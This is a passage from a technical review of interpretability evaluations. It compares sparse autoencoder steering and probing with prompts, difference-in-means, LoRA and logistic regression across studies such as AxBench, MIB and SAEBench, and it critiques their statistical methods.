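Karvonen and colleagues trained their seven architectures on two models. The reconstruction results followed the same trends on both, but the results that depend on labelled concepts did not. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage on SCR with Gemma 2 2B but none with the much smaller Pythia-160M.

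Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model, which probably represents concepts such as professions less robustly, and they base their main conclusions on Gemma. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and SCR has its own problems. A researcher could guard against such doubts by setting a condition for including models beforehand, for instance that an ordinary probe must detect the concept in a model's activations with at least 80% accuracy. The study would then exclude any model that fails the condition, regardless of which method performs better on it.

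How well a metric tracks true quality can also change between models. Chanin changed one property of the synthetic model at a time. SCR's correlation with true quality was +0.90 when the strength of active features varied more, +0.30 when features occurred half as often, and −0.10 when they occurred one and a half times as often. Chanin argues that this range is too wide to come from the sampling of test tasks. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and with so few, the correlation between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.5. The figures are a good reason not to assume that SCR works on a new model, but they are too rough to show which property makes it fail.

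### Steering vectors on forty datasets

Steering offers better evidence about how much results vary between datasets. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested difference-in-means vectors on 40 datasets with two chat models that are now old, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each dataset covered one behaviour, such as sycophancy, and consisted of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The researchers added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded how strongly the model preferred that answer:

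Preference = logit of the answer with the behaviour − logit of the other answer

(A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities.) They then fitted a straight line to preference against strength and called its slope steerability. A positive slope means the vector works as intended.

The slope varied widely between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions. An average can hide this. If the slope is +2 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the average is +0.5, and steering will seem to work in a paper that reports only the average. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the answer was "A" and others when it was "B", although the researchers had balanced the letters when they made the vectors.

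Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and reused the steering vectors made without those instructions. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769 for the original prompts and 0.586 for the changed ones. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

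If that also holds for current models, a study with one model and 20 behaviours gives more information about a steering method than one with ten models and two behaviours. Despite the correlations, steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, especially for Qwen.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from seven versions of the training prompts and proposes two measurements that help to predict where steering will work. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in nearly the same direction as their average, and when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated. Both measurements use only the training activations, so researchers can publish them for every dataset. They shouldn't use them to drop difficult datasets after seeing the results, because that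 would make any method look more reliable.

### Probes on new kinds of question

The winner of a comparison can also change with the dataset. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked inside Gemma 2 for signs that a question can be answered from the information given. Using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, they picked the best single latents from public SAEs and trained linear probes. On new SQuAD questions, the probes had an accuracy of about 0.9 and the best latents about 0.8.

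They then tried both on other kinds of question without retraining, using layer 31:

- On equations, some of which had an unknown variable, the probe and several of the latents did well.
- On another set of passages, a few latents matched the probe.
- On questions about the ages of celebrities, some of whom the model might not know, a few latents did well and the probe did badly.
- On yes-or-no questions, the latents did badly.

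Results were worse overall at layer 20, including on the equations. When the researchers chose latents and trained probes on the yes-or-no questions instead of SQuAD, results on the other datasets were mostly much worse. They could have reported a win for SAEs if they had tested only celebrities at layer 31, but would have reported a loss if they had tested only SQuAD.

Layer 20 did have latents that worked well for the yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities, but selection on SQuAD had not found them. Heindrich and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs have potential and that the problem is the search for latents. But someone who needs a detector now has to rely on that search, so it counts as part of the method.

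### Circuit-finding methods on eleven settings

Papers on circuit-finding methods have often tested them on only one or two tasks and one or two models. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader benchmark, with tasks that include completing sentences with the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset.

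The methods rank the connections between a model's components by importance. To test a ranking, the researchers keep the top connections and give all the others the values they would have on a contrasting input. They then compute

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the contrasting input, and "nothing" means that no connections are kept. If f is 1, the circuit has the same preference as the full model. The researchers repeat this for circuits of different sizes and measure the area between f and 1. A perfect method would score 0, and random rankings score about 0.7.

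The table compares three related methods, and lower scores are better. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection. The other two take several gradient steps to improve the estimate, either between two inputs (EAP-IG-inputs) or between two sets of internal activations (EAP-IG-activations).

| Task and model | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
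|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colours, Qwen | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Colours, Gemma | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Colours, Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Easy science, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
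| Easy science, Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Hard science, Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The three methods tie on GPT-2 small, the model researchers have studied most, so anyone who tested only on that model would miss every difference in the table.

A later competition on the same benchmark produced a more extreme case. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that a method tracing complete paths from input to output scored 0.02 on the names task with GPT-2 small, among the best results. With Qwen, it scored 0.57 on the same task, far worse than most of its rivals, which scored 0.01 or 0.02. The ranking also depended on the measure. One entry did especially well on this score, while another did best on a score that rewards circuits for improving the model's performance. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

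### Combining the settings

A paper with many settings still has to summarise them, and the summary can mislead. The safest start is to compute the difference between the two methods within each setting, because some settings are harder than others for every method. Take an invented comparison of two SAE designs at six layers, scored by sparse probing:

| Layer | Old SAE | New SAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
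| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 0.71 | 0.80 | +0.09 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| 24 | 0.77 | 0.76 | −0.01 |
| Average | 0.748 | 0.758 | +0.01 |

The new SAE raises average accuracy by 0.01 across the six layers, but it improves accuracy only at layer 16. It does worse at three of the other layers and ties at two. Without layer 16, the average difference is −0.006. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.040, so a 95% interval for the average runs from −0.03 to +0.05.

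At layer 16, the old SAE scores 0.71, well below its scores at layers 12 and 20, which suggests that its training run went wrong. The researchers should retrain both SAEs at that layer with new seeds. If the gap between the two SAEs disappears, the claim that the new one is better no longer holds. A gap that remains would support a claim about layer 16 only, which may be interesting but is narrower than the original.

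The three circuit methods show the same problem with real data:

| Summary of the eleven settings | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.075 | **0.068** | 0.095 |
| Settings where it is best or ties for best | 6 | 6 | **7** |
| Worst score | **0.18** | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Each method is best on one summary. Mueller and colleagues correctly report that EAP-IG-inputs performs best on average, but its lead over EAP-IG-activations comes entirely from the two science tasks on Llama. On the other nine settings, EAP-IG-activations is slightly ahead, averaging 0.041 against 0.047. Someone who works on simple tasks could reasonably choose EAP-IG-activations, and someone who needs to avoid a bad failure might prefer plain EAP. Many of the wins are by only 0.01, so the win counts are weak evidence without repeat runs.

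Averages are also misleading when methods skip settings. One competition entry, which combined several methods, has results for only three of the eleven settings, with an average of 0.030 (lower is better). EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.043 on the same three settings, so the entry leads by 0.013. Comparing the entry with EAP-IG-inputs' overall average of 0.068 would inflate that lead to 0.038.

Counting wins works best when one method wins nearly everywhere. Mueller and colleagues also tested whether SAE latents are better than the raw entries of an activation for locating a variable inside a model. In one task, the variable was the carried 1 in a sum. Swapping the carry from "30 + 47", which is 0, into "17 + 25" should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The researchers trained a mask to select which latents or raw entries to swap, and measured how often the answer changed as predicted.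 Averaged over layers, the raw entries did better in all 16 combinations of task, variable and model that had results for both. When only the best layer was counted, the raw entries did better in 13, and the SAEs won the other three by one percentage point each. This consistency is much stronger evidence than a higher average alone, although the 16 comparisons covered only two models and two collections of public SAEs.

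### What counts as an independent repeat

If two methods are equally good, the probability that one of them wins in all six independent settings is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With five settings it is about 6%, so winning all five wouldn't reach the usual 5% threshold. The calculation doesn't hold if the settings aren't independent. For example, a method may win on six neighbouring layers of one model for the same reason each time, and those wins are evidence about only that model.

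The most common mistake of this kind is to treat latents as repeats. Suppose a paper scores the descriptions of 1,000 latents from one SAE, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error seems to be 0.1/√1000, or about 0.003. That is the right figure for the average latent in this particular SAE. But if retraining changes an SAE's average score by a standard deviation of 0.02, then the standard error for the design, with R training runs and L latents from each, is

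√(0.02²/R + 0.1²/(R × L))

| Training runs (R) | Latents per run (L) | Standard error for the design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.009 |

Scoring 100,000 latents from the same SAE instead of 1,000 barely reduces the error. Spreading the 1,000 latents over five training runs cuts it by more than half, with no additional calls to the judge model. The same reasoning applies to adding questions from one dataset or tokens from one text. The sample size for a claim about designs is the number of training runs, and for a claim about language models in general it is the number of models.

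### Choosing the settings in advance

Authors should write down the models, layers, datasets, number of seeds and main summary before running the comparison, because if they pick settings after seeing results, they can nearly always find a few where their method wins. They should then report every setting, including those where the method fails. The settings should also match the paper's claim. A method for detecting deception in chat models needs to be tested on several kinds of deception and at least two families of chat model. Testing one layer of GPT-2 is enough if the paper, including its title, is limited to that layer.

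A full grid of two SAE designs, two models, two layers per model and three training seeds needs 24 SAEs. Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs took about three hours each on an H100, so the grid would take about 72 hours. Researchers with less compute could train each design with three seeds at one layer of one model and one seed at each of the other three model-layer pairs, which needs 12 SAEs and about 36 hours. They would have to assume that results vary about as much between seeds at the other three pairs.

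At least one setting should play no part in tuning. MIB keeps a private set of test questions, which for the names task use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This protects against methods that fit particular examples. But the private questions cover the same tasks and models that developers use for tuning, so a stricter test would hold back a whole model or task. Developers would fix their code and their rule for choosing hyperparameters before running both methods on the held-back model or task with several seeds, and would report the result separately from the average.

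## Steering retested: SAEs against prompts and simple vectors

Much of the hope for steering with SAEs came from one demonstration. In May 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic strengthened a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began mentioning the bridge in its answers. The public could talk to this version, *Golden Gate Claude*, for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), such examples led the researchers to think steering with latents might be promising.

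The demonstration showed that a well-chosen latent can steer a large model. It did not show how many latents work this well, or whether the bridge latent worked better than asking the model to mention the bridge.

### The AxBench comparison

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both questions on a large scale in *AxBench*. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma 2 9B (layers 20 and 31), with 500 concepts for each of the four layers. Each concept was a description of a Gemma Scope latent, written by a language model and published on the website Neuronpedia, such as "References to rental services and associated equipment" or "Layout attributes in a UI design context".

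For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers to instructions, working the concept into each answer. Another 72 ordinary answers from Gemma served as negative examples. The supervised methods were trained on these 144 examples. The SAE method used none of them. It added to the activations the direction of the latent whose description had supplied the concept.

Wu and colleagues also entered a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction w for both detection and steering. During training it changes each activation x to

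x′ = x + m w

where m is the average of the k largest values of w·x in the text, with negative values set to zero. Training adjusts w so that this change makes the 72 positive answers more likely, and penalises values outside the top k.

To score steering, they drew ten instructions per concept and had the steered model answer each one at 14 strengths. GPT-4o mini rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on concept, instruction and fluency, the three scales that Wang and colleagues later borrowed. The overall score is again the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to score steering at that strength.

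| Site | Prompt | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference-in-means | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

The SAE's average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of its answers contained the concept, addressed the instruction and were readable, because any answer that does all three scores at least 1. With the prompt, at least 45% of answers did all three.

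The SAE's loss to difference-in-means is less clear-cut than it looks from the averages. Difference-in-means won on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, and on only 52.2% at layer 31 of the larger model. The prompt beat the SAE on 94.5% of concepts.

ReFT-r1's steering performance depends heavily on the model and layer. It reached 91% of the prompt's score at layer 10 of the small model, but only 37% at layer 31 of the large one. The abstract describes it as competitive on both detection and steering, but for steering this is true mainly of the small model. Its steering scores may have been lower because Wu and colleagues chose its settings by detection accuracy, whereas they chose LoRA's by steering. But ReFT-r1 also had more settings to tune than the simpler methods. The settings they list for it on the small model allow 192 combinations, while difference-in-means and the SAE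 had only the steering strength to tune.

### Labels, descriptions and word counts

AxBench also tested detection on new texts with and without the concept. Some of the texts without it used a related word in another sense.

| Detector | Labelled examples | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | yes | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | yes | 0.938 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | yes | 0.917 |
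| Bag-of-words | yes | 0.914 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | no | 0.695 |

Letting the SAE use the labels to choose its latent closed 0.222 of the 0.247 gap to difference-in-means, or about 90%, so most of the SAE's poor result came from the latent it had to use. If a latent's description is wrong, AxBench tests the latent on a concept it doesn't represent, while the other methods train on text written to fit the description. Wu and colleagues accept that the quality of the descriptions partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

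The choice of concepts also helped the SAE in one respect. Every concept came from the SAE's own list, so each had a latent that supposedly matched it. A user who starts with their own concept may find no latent that matches it.

The bag-of-words detector fits a logistic regression to the counts of words in a text, without using Gemma's activations. It still came within 0.003 of the SAE with a label-chosen latent and beat it at two of the four sites. A high score on these texts is therefore weak evidence that a method has read anything from the model's activations. The way the texts were made may have helped the bag-of-words detector. GPT-4o mini wrote all the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negative ones, so a detector could score higher by recognising the writer. Wu and colleagues say that bag-of-words exploits statistical biases in text generated by language models.

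For steering, the labels didn't help the SAE. The latents chosen using labels averaged 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 for those chosen by description. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, picking the latents whose activity correlates best with a behaviour is not the best way to produce that behaviour.

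### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

A latent can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B that is active on "primary". Strengthening it moderately did nothing useful, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school". Strengthening a latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

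They propose an output score to tell such latents apart before any steering experiment:

1. Multiply the latent's direction by the model's output matrix, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strengthen the latent.
3. Find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and compute P = (1 − r/V) × p, where r is its rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
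4. Subtract the value of P without the intervention.

The "hair" latent scored 0.808, and the "primary" latent scored 0.000005. Computing the score requires no labels, but it takes about six seconds per latent on an A40 graphics processor, or 27 hours for an SAE with 16,384 latents.

In their first test, Arad and colleagues discarded latents with low output scores and counted how often the 20 promoted tokens appeared in the steered text. This roughly doubled the count, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. The random control is useful, but the test is partly circular because the score and the count use the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a better test because a judge checks the steered text for the described concept.

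| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues scored it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE without a filter, as Arad and colleagues scored it | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues scored it | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the third row with the first. Much of that gain was already present in the second row, their own SAE before filtering. Filtering multiplied that SAE's score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 20, the filtered SAE reached 86.7% of the score of ReFT-r1, the best rival of its kind. The paper gives this figure as 90.7%, which is the ratio to LoRA.

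They suggest that the unfiltered scores rose because they had sampled different instructions, or because judge models are unstable. They had also changed the judge to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lowered the steered model's temperature (which makes its choice of words less random), and drawn instructions from three datasets where Wu and colleagues had used one.

They also changed the order of averaging. Suppose a method produces two fluent answers, one that contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and one that follows the instruction but omits the concept. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean for each answer, which is zero both times. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the answers, giving 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and then compute

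3 / (1/1 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.2

Averaging first can never lower a score, and here it turns two failures into a good result. The other methods' scores came directly from AxBench, which uses the stricter order, so the SAE's higher score than ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is not evidence that the SAE steers better.

The filter creates a second mismatch because it removes concepts as well as latents. In a wider sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 discarded about 60% of latents. If the stricter threshold of 0.1 kept 30% of the AxBench concepts, the SAE would average 0.546 on those and have no latent for the rest. Scoring the missing concepts as zero would lower its average to 0.16. The concepts that pass the filter may also be easier for every method, so the other methods need to be scored on the same subset.

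Wang and colleagues' results also support the idea behind the filter. Selecting latents by their effect, with a different measure, improved steering on all three of their models, though least on Gemma 2 9B, the model in the table. But passing such a filter doesn't guarantee that a latent is easy to steer with. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded latents with little effect on the output, then measured how much strength the others needed. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining latents at layer 20 still hadn't responded at the highest strength, compared with 46% at layer 36. Arad and colleagues had found the highest output scores in later layers, so a claim about the best layer for steering needs a test at several layers.

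### SAE latents against difference-in-means on other tasks

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared SAE directions with difference-in-means directions on tasks with checkable answers. Both methods started from the same pairs of prompts, one with an instruction or worked examples and one without. Difference-in-means averaged the change in activations, while the SAE method looked for a latent that became active only when the instruction or examples were present. The SAE method therefore had the same information as difference-in-means, unlike AxBench's main SAE entry.

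For the formatting tasks, Xie steered Gemma 2 9B's chat version without giving it the instruction, and compared the results with the instruction alone:

| Required format | Difference-in-means (%) | Best SAE latent (%) | Instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case | 95.6 | 92.2 | 80.0 |
| Upper case | 65.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 |

On a third format, JSON, difference-in-means reached 97.6% and the best latent reached 43.9%. The two did about equally well in most of the ten languages. The latent that worked best for upper case had a description about rules and conditions in user agreements. Searching the descriptions for "capital letters" wouldn't have turned it up, and AxBench's SAE entry had the same problem.

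On mathematics, Xie used the base versions of both Gemma models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The chosen latent beat difference-in-means in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the latent raised the small model's accuracy from 5.8% to 18.9%, while difference-in-means raised it to 13.0%. But starting the answer with the word "Since" gave 18.4%, and putting eight worked examples in the prompt gave 27.3%. Matching the effect of one well-chosen word is a modest success, but without that baseline the result would have looked like a threefold gain in reasoning.

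Xie ran each experiment once, at one layer per model, so the small differences may not hold in repeat runs or at other layers. Some of the large differences favor one kind of vector and some favor the other, which is enough to show that neither kind is better for every task.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make the most ambitious case for SAEs. Instead of Neuronpedia's descriptions, they labeled latents with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each of 11 forums, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which each latent was active, and matched latents to tags such as "baseball". They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with output scores below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches.

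With these latents and tags, steering Gemma 2 9B scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA on several forums. Prompts still did better. Holding this result to the standards of the original shows how much else had changed:

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 latent descriptions per site | The 50 best matches between latents and tags per forum |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
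| Intervention | Adds the latent's direction | Fixes the latent at a chosen value |
| Choice of strength | For each concept, from 14 values, on 5 instructions | For each match, from 20 values, on 15 instructions at a time |
| Filter | None | Frequency of the tag, output score, quality of the match |
| Rival methods | All run on the same concepts | Prompt rerun; LoRA and others copied from AxBench |

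The entry on strength contradicts Jørgensen and Hansen, who write that Wu and colleagues used one strength for all latents and present choosing a strength for each latent as their own improvement. AxBench states that Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for every concept and method. It also plots the distribution of the best strengths across concepts, which would make no sense with only one strength. The misunderstanding may come from an appendix, where Wu and colleagues say they held the strength constant while tuning other settings.

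A real difference remains, because choosing a steering strength on 15 instructions is more reliable than choosing it on five. Using only five handicaps steering methods but not prompts, which have no strength to choose. This difference probably doesn't explain much of the gain, though, because Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents and their Neuronpedia descriptions, and got results largely in line with AxBench's.

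The intervention is unlikely to explain the gain too, because the average for Wu and colleagues' SAE fell from 0.165 to 0.088 when they fixed latents at a value instead of adding directions. The gain also doesn't depend on the very sparse SAEs that Jørgensen and Hansen used, since denser ones steered about as well. That leaves the choice of latents and labels. Better labels can't be the whole explanation, because in one check the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions.

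The comparison with LoRA is much weaker, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's old concepts while the SAEs were tested on new ones. New concepts such as "baseball" and "dinosaur" are easier to work into an answer than old ones such as "C/C++ programming syntax elements such as data types". Prompts also scored clearly higher with the new labels than in AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understood simple labels better. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, so the result doesn't show that SAEs match LoRA on the same concepts.

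Selecting latents also changes what the test measures. AxBench measures how well a sampled latent steers towards its description, while Jørgensen and Hansen measure how well the most promising latents steer towards the tags that fit them best. Someone who wants to steer a model towards tax law needs to know whether any latent will do it, and the average over 50 selected matches doesn't show that.

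Their study is careful in other ways. They developed the procedure on layer 32 and seven forums, and kept layer 17 and the other four forums out of the tuning. They report that they couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a public set of SAEs, so their positive result covers one model.

Their examples also raise a doubt about the judge. For the label "spain", the steered model answered a request for a code block with a comment in Spanish and a program that prints "Hola mundo", and the judge gave it zero for the concept. An answer full of the word "hypertrophy" got zero for "training". Prompted models are likely to use the label itself, so a judge this literal could favour prompts. A trial with Danish students found no clear sign of this bias but was too small to rule it out.

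### Is a prompt a fair baseline?

Like Peng and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompts have an advantage because models are trained to follow instructions. The AxBench scores fit this. From the small model to the large one, the prompt's average over the two sites rose from 0.71 to 1.07, while difference-in-means stayed at 0.24 and the SAE went from 0.164 to 0.166. Larger chat models tend to follow instructions better, which helps prompts but not fixed vectors.

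Prompting in AxBench also had outside help from GPT-4o mini, which wrote a detailed prompt for each concept. The prompts told Gemma to include the concept even where it seemed out of place, and sometimes gave examples. GPT-4o mini then judged the answers. If it misread a concept's description, it could make the same mistake when writing the prompt and when judging the answers, and the prompt would still score well.

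A prompt is still a fair baseline for someone who wants to control a chat model, because the developers have already trained the model to follow instructions and every user can benefit from that training. A paper that recommends SAE steering for this purpose has to compare it with a good prompt.

Prompting is a poor baseline for testing the claim that a latent's direction represents a concept inside the model, because a latent can represent dinosaurs well and still be worse than a prompt at producing text about them. Random directions and difference-in-means vectors of the same strength are more informative baselines for this claim. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and think it is more useful in research, where it can confirm what a latent does.

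AxBench's result in favour of prompts may not hold for every use. Wu and colleagues mention that users can get round prompts with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions. A direction added inside the model might be harder for users to override, but AxBench didn't test that. Prompts can also do worse on ordinary tasks, as in Xie's experiments, where both kinds of vector produced lower-case text more reliably than the instruction did.

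### What both sides' evidence supports

AxBench is good evidence that choosing a latent by its automatic description and adding its direction to the activations is a poor way to control a chat model. The replies don't contradict this, but they add good evidence that latents differ greatly in their effect on the output, and that steering improves when they are chosen by this effect or by matching them to human labels. AxBench therefore doesn't show that SAEs can't steer, and its title claims only that simple baselines did better.

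The replies' stronger claims, that selected latents compete with ReFT-r1 or LoRA, rely on comparing scores from different concepts or different judging. No study here shows an SAE beating a good prompt at adding a concept to a chat model's answers. It is unclear whether well-chosen latents beat difference-in-means, because Xie's results vary with the task and neither reply reran difference-in-means on its own concepts.

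One experiment could settle most of this. People would first list the concepts they want to steer toward, without looking at any SAE. Every method would get the same labelled examples and validation instructions, which the researchers could also use to choose an SAE latent by its effect on the output. They would rerun difference-in-means, ReFT-r1, LoRA and the prompt with the same judge and order of averaging. If the SAE had no usable latent for a concept, it would score zero on that concept, so selection could improve the SAE's score only by finding better latents, not by dropping hard concepts.

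## Detection and circuits retested: SAEs against logistic regression and neurons

Detection methods are easier to compare than steering methods, because a labelled test set shows which classifier makes fewer mistakes, without ratings from a judge model. The argument for SAEs was that a probe on a few latents might do better than one on raw activations when training examples are few, labels are wrong or the text is unfamiliar. A probe on raw activations has thousands of weights and can fit accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a probe on a few latents, each standing for one concept, is less able to do so.

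In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed raw-activation probes on an artificial dataset about biological weapons. They used only one dataset, and their way of combining tokens suited the SAE much better than the raw activations.

### 113 detection tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an athlete plays basketball. The sae-probes metric, the most reliable in Chanin's audit, uses these datasets. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the baselines worked best, and only the last token of each text.

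The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers tried ten settings of each baseline per dataset and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data. For the SAE probes, they chose latents in the same way as SAEBench's sparse probing, but used 16 or 128 of them. They used SAEs of three widths, which gave six SAE probes. With ten settings per probe, the SAEs had 60 tries per dataset and the baselines had 50, so a lack of tuning can't explain a loss by the SAEs. The researchers also chose the SAEs' sparsity partly from test scores, which slightly favoured the SAEs.

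A method that is worse on average can still be worth having if it wins on some tasks and a user can tell which ones. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured what SAE probes add to a set of candidate methods:

Gain = test AUROC of the method chosen from baselines and SAE probes − test AUROC of the method chosen from baselines alone

Both choices use only validation data. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test, and an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. A user with both would pick the SAE probe for its higher validation score and get 0.87 on the test, a gain of −0.02 over using logistic regression alone. Choosing by test score would hide this loss because it would select logistic regression, but a real user can't see test scores before choosing.

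The procedure needs validation data that resemble the test data, so when the researchers corrupted the labels or changed the kind of text, they instead compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced examples | SAE probe chosen on 14 of 113 tasks; average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
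| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | SAE probe no better on average |
| Shifted data | Other languages, altered names, harder versions (8 tasks) | SAE probe often worse |

With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probes. This gave them many chances to help at the smallest sample sizes, where the argument for SAE probes was strongest.

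One of the shifted tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". One latent did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate this limitation. The researchers also had a language model rank the latents by relevance and dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a task about logical entailment, much less than the SAE probes had lost through the shift.

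Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar. The evidence is strong on the study's question of whether someone with labelled examples should add these SAE probes to their toolkit. As in AxBench's detection test, there was little reason to use an SAE when labels were available.

### An advantage that came from pooling

Kantamneni and colleagues also investigated why Bricken and colleagues had found that the SAE beat the baseline. A concept may appear anywhere in a text, so Bricken and colleagues took each latent's highest value over all the tokens, which is called max-pooling. They did the same for each entry of the activation in the baseline, but max-pooling suits only the SAE.

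For example, suppose activations have two entries and a concept lies along the direction (1, 1), so a probe scores a token by adding its entries. A text has two tokens, with activations (3, −3) and (−3, 3). Both score 0, so the concept is absent. Max-pooling each entry across the tokens gives (3, 3), which scores 6, higher than the 4 scored by a token at (2, 2) that has the concept. A latent for the concept would be 0 on both tokens, so its maximum would correctly be 0.

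Kantamneni and colleagues replaced this baseline with an attention-pooled probe, which learns where to look as well as what to look for:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector q determines each token's weight, and v is used to detect the concept in that token's activation. The probe combines whole activations, unlike max-pooling, which can take each entry from a different token.

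| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2 |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6 |
| Better of the two, by validation | Last token or attention-pooled, by validation | 8.7 |

SAE probes won nine times as often once they could read the whole text, but more than half of those wins disappeared when the baseline could read it too. A paper that stopped at the second row would report only the increase. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but the paper says it used 60, so some are presumably missing from this comparison. Four wins are too few to show what kind of task still favours an SAE.

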